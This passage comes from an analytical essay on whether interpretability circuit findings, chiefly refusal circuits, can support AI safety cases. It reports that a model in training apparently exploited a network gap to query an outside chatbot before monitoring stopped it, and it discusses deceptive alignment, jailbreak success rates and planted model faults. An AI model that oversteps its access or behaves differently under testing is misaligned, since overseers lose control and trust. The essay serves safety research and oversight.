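where A contains the total effects in the source under a given intervention, ‖A‖ measures their size, d is the number of variables, and γ is the most that the network can amplify an allowed change in the mechanisms. The powers appear because a local change can spread along every path that passes through it. With γ = 2 and ten variables, the sum in brackets is already 1,022. For the average of a single outcome, they derive a tighter bound that follows only the changes that can reach that outcome.

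They tested the method on three families of synthetic models and one real ecological dataset. One synthetic family has the two-variable pattern with a hidden cause, for which no formula exists. On all four benchmarks, the intervals contained the true value when the allowed shift was as large as the real one. The tighter bound gave intervals several times narrower than the general bound did. Sometimes only the tighter bound's intervals were narrow enough to count as informative, even under a lenient standard that allowed widths of up to ten times the average effect size.

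Felekis and colleagues didn't test the method on language models, and their bounds for linear models don't cover a transformer's attention heads and MLP blocks, which are nonlinear. Even if the bounds covered these components, an auditor without access to a new checkpoint would need a trustworthy limit on how far training had changed each one. If the limit was too small, the interval could exclude the true effect, and the auditor would have no data from the new model with which to detect the mistake.

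## What circuit findings can support in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It also puts the argument's assumptions in writing. For example, an auditor who can't examine a model's latest checkpoint has to assume something about how much training has changed it. Engineers have long written safety cases for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants, and AI developers have begun to adopt them.

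### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes three parts of a safety case. A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system, such as that it lacks some harmful capability. Evidence consists of test results and other facts that people can trust. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

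Suppose a developer claims that its chatbot won't help members of the public carry out cyberattacks, and offers as evidence that the chatbot declined 990 of 1,000 test requests. The developer has to explain why those requests resemble the ones the public will make, and why a failure rate of 1% is acceptable. The developer also has to state the conditions of use, because a model that is safe as a chatbot may not be safe when it can run code on a company's servers.

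Lee and colleagues list mechanistic evidence as one of seven families of evidence, alongside others such as test results, expert judgement and data from operation. A circuit finding would usually support a causal argument that the model behaves safely because of how it works. Such an argument is attractive because knowing the cause of a behaviour can help predict what the model will do in untested cases, but those predictions are reliable only to the extent that the finding carries over to those cases.

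Lee and colleagues doubt that this kind of argument can add much to a safety case. They write that the internal mechanisms of large networks can't be interpreted in causal terms. This claim is too strong for particular behaviours, several of which researchers have traced in detail, but it is fair for any current model as a whole. They also point out that traditional safety cases assume a system that stays the same until its next design change. But an AI application often runs on another company's model, which that company can update without notice.

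To be useful in a safety case, a circuit finding should cover enough of the behaviour, come from the checkpoint in use, and be based on prompts that represent real use. Safety cases are mostly about errors, and the IOI circuit missed most of GPT-2's errors, so its coverage would be poor.

### What developers ask for

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI concedes that such cases are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

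Two months later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described four kinds of protection: aligning the model, confining it to sandboxed environments, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring its behaviour. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model.

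Before staff use a model outside the sandbox, OpenAI tests it for particular failures, such as getting around security restrictions, and replays records of past coding work to see how it tends to behave. For public release, OpenAI runs further tests, including automated attacks. It also assesses how easy the model is to monitor, for example whether it writes out an intention to cheat in its chain of thought. These tests give evidence about what the model does and writes, and they don't require knowing which components are responsible.

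A refusal circuit would bear on alignment, which matters more for preventing harm once the model leaves the sandbox. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring.

Circuit evidence in a review could also come from outside assessors. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced in November 2026 that four organisations would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring, with access to a secure on-site environment. One of them, Goodfire, specialises in interpretability.

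Two years earlier, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) had extracted up to 34 million sparse features from the fine-tuned version of Claude 3 Sonnet that customers were using. Some features related to deception, power-seeking and sycophancy, and changing their strength changed the model's output.

Templeton and colleagues warned against reading too much into the existence of such features, since a model can represent the concept of lying without being disposed to lie. They also had no rigorous way to check whether the features faithfully captured the model's computation. Their evidence came from the model in use, so it was current, but that doesn't solve either problem. A safety case would also need the interpretation to hold for inputs unlike the ones they studied.

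### An argument about refusal

A developer might argue that a model declines harmful requests because of mechanism M, and that M will operate in deployment. This argument has four premises, and each needs its own evidence.

| Premise | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| M causes refusal on the tested prompts | Patching in both directions, repeated searches, and a check on prompts that the search didn't use |
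| Prompts in deployment engage M | Measurements of M on a representative sample of real requests, including attempts to get around refusal |
| No other path overrides M | A systematic search for cases where M is active and the model complies anyway |
| M survives the next update | The same tests on the new version, or good reason to think that the update left M and its inputs intact |

The argument needs all four premises, so doubts about them add up. If the developer is 95% confident in each, the chance that at least one is false is about 19% assuming the premises are independent, and at most 20% otherwise. If a premise is false, the model might still decline harmful requests because of something other than M, but M would no longer be the reason to expect it to.

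### Whether M causes refusal on the tested prompts

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) provide some of the most relevant evidence in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*. They fine-tuned the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways: ordinary SFT, reasoning-augmented SFT (which puts a written chain of reasoning before each safety decision) and odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO).

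To find the components behind refusal, the researchers patched activations between 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. They patched whole layers first, then the MLP blocks and strongest attention heads in the five most influential layers. In the table, components with a positive effect promote refusal, and those with a negative effect work against it. StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak are collections of harmful prompts, most of them disguised in some way.

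| Model and training | StrongREJECT: attacks that succeeded | WildJailbreak: attacks that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused | Main result of patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, SFT | 34.3% | 47.8% | 59.6% | One head works against refusal (−0.33) |
| Llama, reasoning | 6.7% | 45.3% | 42.8% | One MLP block dominates (+0.90) |
| Llama, ORPO | 1.2% | 21.8% | 34.4% | Effects spread over many MLP blocks |
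| Gemma, SFT | 31.0% | 44.2% | 36.0% | All components have similar effects (+0.24 to +0.47) |
| Gemma, reasoning | 7.9% | 38.6% | 0.8% | MLP blocks dominate, in both directions (−0.44, +0.25) |
| Gemma, ORPO | 0.0% | 3.4% | 31.6% | All components have similar effects (+0.24 to +0.47) |
| Qwen, SFT | 7.4% | 35.3% | 62.4% | Late MLP blocks promote refusal |
| Qwen, reasoning | 4.3% | 36.6% | 24.0% | One MLP block works against refusal (−0.36) |
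| Qwen, ORPO | 3.8% | 18.8% | 32.0% | Late MLP blocks promote refusal (one at +0.48) |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the training method shapes how a model computes refusal. They extracted each model's refusal direction, the average difference between its activations on harmful and harmless prompts. In all three model families, the directions after SFT and ORPO were closer to each other than either was to the direction after reasoning-augmented training.

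The study's design doesn't fully separate the effect of the training method from the effect of the data. SFT used 20,000 prompts, but ORPO requires a rejected answer for every prompt, so it used a different set of 11,179. The study also used the same random seed throughout. Without several runs of each method, it's hard to tell how much of the difference between two methods' circuits would also appear between two runs of the same method.

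The evidence for the first premise is decent but incomplete. When Nguyen and colleagues resampled the prompts, the effects of the top components stayed clearly different from zero. The ranking of components was less dependable. Its correlation between samples was 0.93 for Gemma after reasoning-augmented training but only 0.45 after SFT and 0.39 after ORPO. The low correlations are unsurprising, since components with nearly equal effects swap places easily, but they mean a developer couldn't name a small M in those two models. Measuring components one at a time also doesn't establish that together they account for the refusal. Researchers would have to run the circuit alone and measure its faithfulness to establish that.

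Nguyen and colleagues' results don't support their further claim that circuits predict weaknesses that standard behavioural evaluation can't detect. They identified the weaknesses with StrongREJECT, a behavioural test, and connected them to the circuits afterwards. An auditor who had seen only Gemma's circuits would also have had no reason to expect its SFT and ORPO versions to differ in how well they resist attacks. The circuits of the two versions look much the same, yet 31% of the StrongREJECT attacks succeeded against one and none against the other.

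### Whether deployment prompts engage M

Reasoning-augmented SFT protected Llama much better against one collection of attacks than the other. It cut the success rate of StrongREJECT attacks from 65.5% in the base model to 6.7%, but the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks fell only from 55.5% to 45.3%. A safety case based only on StrongREJECT would look strong even though nearly half of the WildJailbreak attacks still succeed.

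These figures don't show why the attacks succeeded. M may not have responded to the disguised requests, in which case the second premise is false and the developer needs training data with more varied disguises. Or M may have responded but been overridden by something else, in which case the third premise is false and more such data may not help. Behavioural tests can't distinguish these failures, but researchers could by measuring M during the successful attacks, which is an advantage of internal evidence.

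Following earlier work, Nguyen and colleagues separate the layers where a model recognises a harmful request from those where it carries out the refusal. In the Gemma model with reasoning-augmented training, pushing activations towards refusal in the recognition layers cut the success of WildJailbreak attacks by up to 18.8 percentage points, compared with 5.8 in the execution layers. This would make sense if many attacks work by escaping recognition, but the evidence is indirect. A push in an earlier layer also has more layers left in which to take effect, which could also explain the difference. In Qwen with the same training, the two sets of layers largely coincided.

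A representative sample of real use is hard to get before release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that staff used for long-running tasks. The model failed in new ways that the pre-deployment evaluations hadn't captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from those failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. A circuit search on the same kinds of prompt as the original evaluations would probably have missed the failures too.

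During a long task, a model can also take an unwanted action while carrying out a harmless request. Even a refusal mechanism that worked every time would not prevent this, because there is no harmful request to refuse. The safety case would therefore need a separate claim about what the model does on its own initiative.

Even if 3,000 randomly chosen harmful requests all engage M, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.1% (at 95% confidence), or 1,000 failures per million such requests. This bound also assumes that future requests come from the same distribution, but attackers reuse and share the prompts that work rather than choosing prompts at random.

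### Whether another path overrides M

This is probably the hardest premise to establish, because it requires showing that something doesn't exist. Patching can't rule out a path that was inactive on the tested prompts, as some paths outside GPT-2's IOI circuit seem to have been.

In the refusal experiments, the same attention head works against refusal in all three Llama versions and competes with components that promote it. The head's effect is −0.33 after SFT, −0.20 after reasoning-augmented training and −0.15 after ORPO. The components that promote refusal presumably outweigh this head on most of the tested prompts. Whether they also do so on other prompts depends on their margin over the head, and an average effect over 256 pairs doesn't show how small that margin can be.

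A better test is to collect every harmful request that the model answered, whether from deliberate attacks or ordinary use, and check whether M was active on each one. If M was always inactive, the result casts doubt on the second premise but not the third. A single case where M was fully active and the model still complied would refute the claim that nothing overrides M. Zhang and colleagues took a similar approach to IOI, finding what the published circuit lacked by looking at prompts that the model got wrong.

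The argument that a model refuses because of M is harder to make the more widely refusal is spread across the model's components. Nguyen and colleagues had little success strengthening refusal in the SFT version of Gemma through a single head, and they suspect that other heads compensated. That redundancy may be good for safety because no single fault would remove refusal. But M then becomes a large part of the network, so attributing refusal to M adds little to the observation that the model refuses.

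### Whether M survives the next update

Nguyen and colleagues found that models trained for the same goal by different methods can have different mechanisms. A developer who changed from SFT to reasoning-augmented training therefore couldn't assume that the old analysis of M still applied. Nguyen and colleagues trained each version separately from the base model, so their results don't show what happens when a developer updates a released model.

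Evidence on whether findings carry over from one stage of training to the next is mixed. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports the effect of adding the refusal direction from the Llama-3.1-8B base model to the activations of two post-trained versions. The SFT version then refused 85% of inputs, more than the base model did under the same treatment. The direction worked less well in the instruction-tuned version, and the paper suggests that preference training had reduced that version's internal tendency to refuse. The best layer for extracting a refusal direction was the same in all three versions, but the best token position was different in each. Someone who measured a post-trained version at the base model's token position could therefore underestimate its refusal mechanism.

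The test also has to measure the effect of M's components in the updated model, because finding them there isn't enough. The heads behind hint-following were still present after post-training, but the model's use of them had changed, and the same could happen to heads that promote refusal.

Companies that build on another developer's model have a more basic problem, because they may not learn that it has been updated and usually can't patch it if they do. Lee and colleagues note that these companies can't freeze the configuration they assessed. Their safety case would have to depend on the developer's analysis, or on behavioural tests they can run themselves whenever the model changes.

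### Test models with planted faults

An auditor also needs to know whether the method would reveal a problem if there were one. Researchers usually test this by giving a model a known fault and seeing whether investigators can detect it. They call such a model a model organism, and typically make one by fine-tuning on narrow data, such as documents that assert a false claim.

Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, give reason to doubt that these models are realistic. They examined 33 of them, built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts, some gave harmful advice, one had acquired a fondness for cats from lists of numbers, and some were hiding a secret word. For each, they ran the model before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 passages of unrelated text and computed

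δ_j = average of ( h_j after fine-tuning − h_j before ),

where h_j is the middle layer's residual stream at token j. They did this for only the first five tokens of each passage.

This average often revealed the training topic, even though the text had nothing to do with the planted behaviour. That would be unexpected if fine-tuning had changed only that behaviour. When Minder and colleagues converted the difference into tokens for a model trained on false facts about baking, the top tokens included "Culinary". Adding the difference to a model's activations made it write text that resembled its training data.

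An AI agent then tried to work out what each model had been trained on. With these clues, it was more than twice as good at identifying the general topic as agents that could only chat with the models, and more than 30 times as good at identifying specific details. The task was easy because the training had left traces of its subject matter throughout the model, including in places where a naturally acquired fault would probably leave none.

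Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. Every training example shared one topic, so the model could lower its loss by always favouring that topic. When they removed this bias, the models did worse on the fine-tuning data and better on unrelated text, as expected if they had overfitted. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the bias, though in some cases the models then learned the planted behaviour less well. The researchers can't rule out other remaining artefacts.

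Those experiments measured activations, not circuits, so they don't show that circuit searches have the same problem, but the concern still applies. If a method finds the planted fault in nine out of ten narrowly fine-tuned models, a safety case shouldn't use 90% as the method's detection rate for faults that arise in ordinary post-training, where the data are far more varied. A fairer trial would use models trained on mixed data and first check that simple comparisons of activations don't reveal the planted fault.

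### Rerunning the analysis on every checkpoint

Repeating the circuit analysis after each update would largely solve the problem of outdated findings. Researchers would measure M in the version about to be released, so the developer wouldn't need to assume that it had survived the update. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, recommends evaluations tied to a specific model version. Ulurmak and Kurban recorded each mechanistic result with the checkpoints tested and the kind of intervention, and narrowed the claim when those details were missing.

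Rerunning the search would do much less to support the other premises. If the original prompts omitted a kind of attack, the new search will omit it too. A path that stays inactive on the test prompts will go undetected at every checkpoint. A new system prompt or tool can also matter, because it changes the model's inputs even when the weights stay the same.

Searches on equivalent prompts can return different circuits, so researchers would have to repeat the search within each model version before attributing a changed circuit to the update. A model's behavior can also vary between identical runs. When Nguyen and colleagues ran one Gemma checkpoint twice with the same settings, hardware and software, its responses to 18 of 256 harmless prompts changed from refusal to compliance.

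During training, a checkpoint may not be available in time for circuit analysis. According to 日本時事新聞, an OpenAI model in training exploited a gap in its network settings on September 20, 2026, and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Automated monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and staff stopped the job about two and a half hours later. Staff analysing circuits in the last saved checkpoint would have been studying slightly older weights and would have had to predict the behaviour, whereas monitoring only had to detect it.

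Repeating a measurement can even weaken the evidence if developers start to optimise for the result. Ulurmak and Kurban organise their survey around Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. If a team adjusts its training until M looks strong on the standard prompts, the measurement may have improved because refusal has become more reliable, or only because M now responds more to those prompts. Ulurmak and Kurban want researchers to validate internal indicators before anyone uses them as safety metrics. A developer could also guard against this problem by keeping some prompts secret from the training team.

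### One layer among several, or a guarantee

People who want to use circuit evidence now can argue that a safety case need not rest on it alone. OpenAI's four kinds of protection are meant to back each other up, so that if one fails, another prevents the harm, limits it or raises an alarm. Barez and colleagues likewise treat mechanistic interpretability as one method among many and discuss how it can complement behavioural tests. On this view, a circuit finding that holds only for some prompts is still useful because it can suggest new tests, help investigators explain an incident, or give an early sign that an update has changed something important.

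How much protection an extra layer adds depends on whether the layers fail on the same requests. Suppose a model fails to refuse 5% of harmful requests and a separate filter also misses 5%. If the failures are independent, only 0.25% of harmful requests get past both. If the same disguised requests get past both, the figure is 5% and the filter adds no protection. A developer who only lists the layers hasn't shown that their failures are independent. Circuit analysis could help test this by showing whether the model and the filter rely on similar cues.

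The argument for demanding a guarantee of transfer is that readers of a safety case want to know about deployment, and a finding about test prompts is relevant to deployment only if some assumption connects the two. Joshi and colleagues argue that interpretability researchers should state such assumptions openly. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety. A detailed circuit diagram may persuade a review board more than it should, especially if nobody on the board can judge how the researchers chose the prompts.

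The concern is greatest for deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well under testing while pursuing other aims. Barez and colleagues identify this as a failure that behavioural measures don't handle reliably, and it is perhaps the best reason to look inside models. But such a model would by definition treat tests and deployment differently, so a mechanism measured only during tests might not be the one the model uses in deployment. This would make it the hardest case in which to verify that circuit evidence transfers.

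Requiring a guarantee that findings transfer would exclude almost all circuit evidence today. The intervals from Felekis and colleagues apply to linear models, and the guarantee from Anani and colleagues covers small changes to the dataset used to find the circuit, with the model held fixed. Behavioural tests have no general guarantee of transfer either. A regulator who demanded one only from interpretability would be left with behavioural evidence, which has the same weakness and reveals less about causes.

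A more workable rule is to ask for more evidence when the safety case depends more on the finding. If a developer uses M to decide which attacks to test next, patching results on a few hundred prompts are enough, because a mistake only wastes some testing time. If the developer cites M as a reason to monitor the model less or give it access to more systems, reviewers should expect measurements from the exact version in use, on prompts collected from comparable use and from people trying to defeat it, with every known failure traced. The developer should also say in advance what result would lead it to restore the monitoring. None of the refusal studies so far comes close to that standard, so the monitoring should stay for now.
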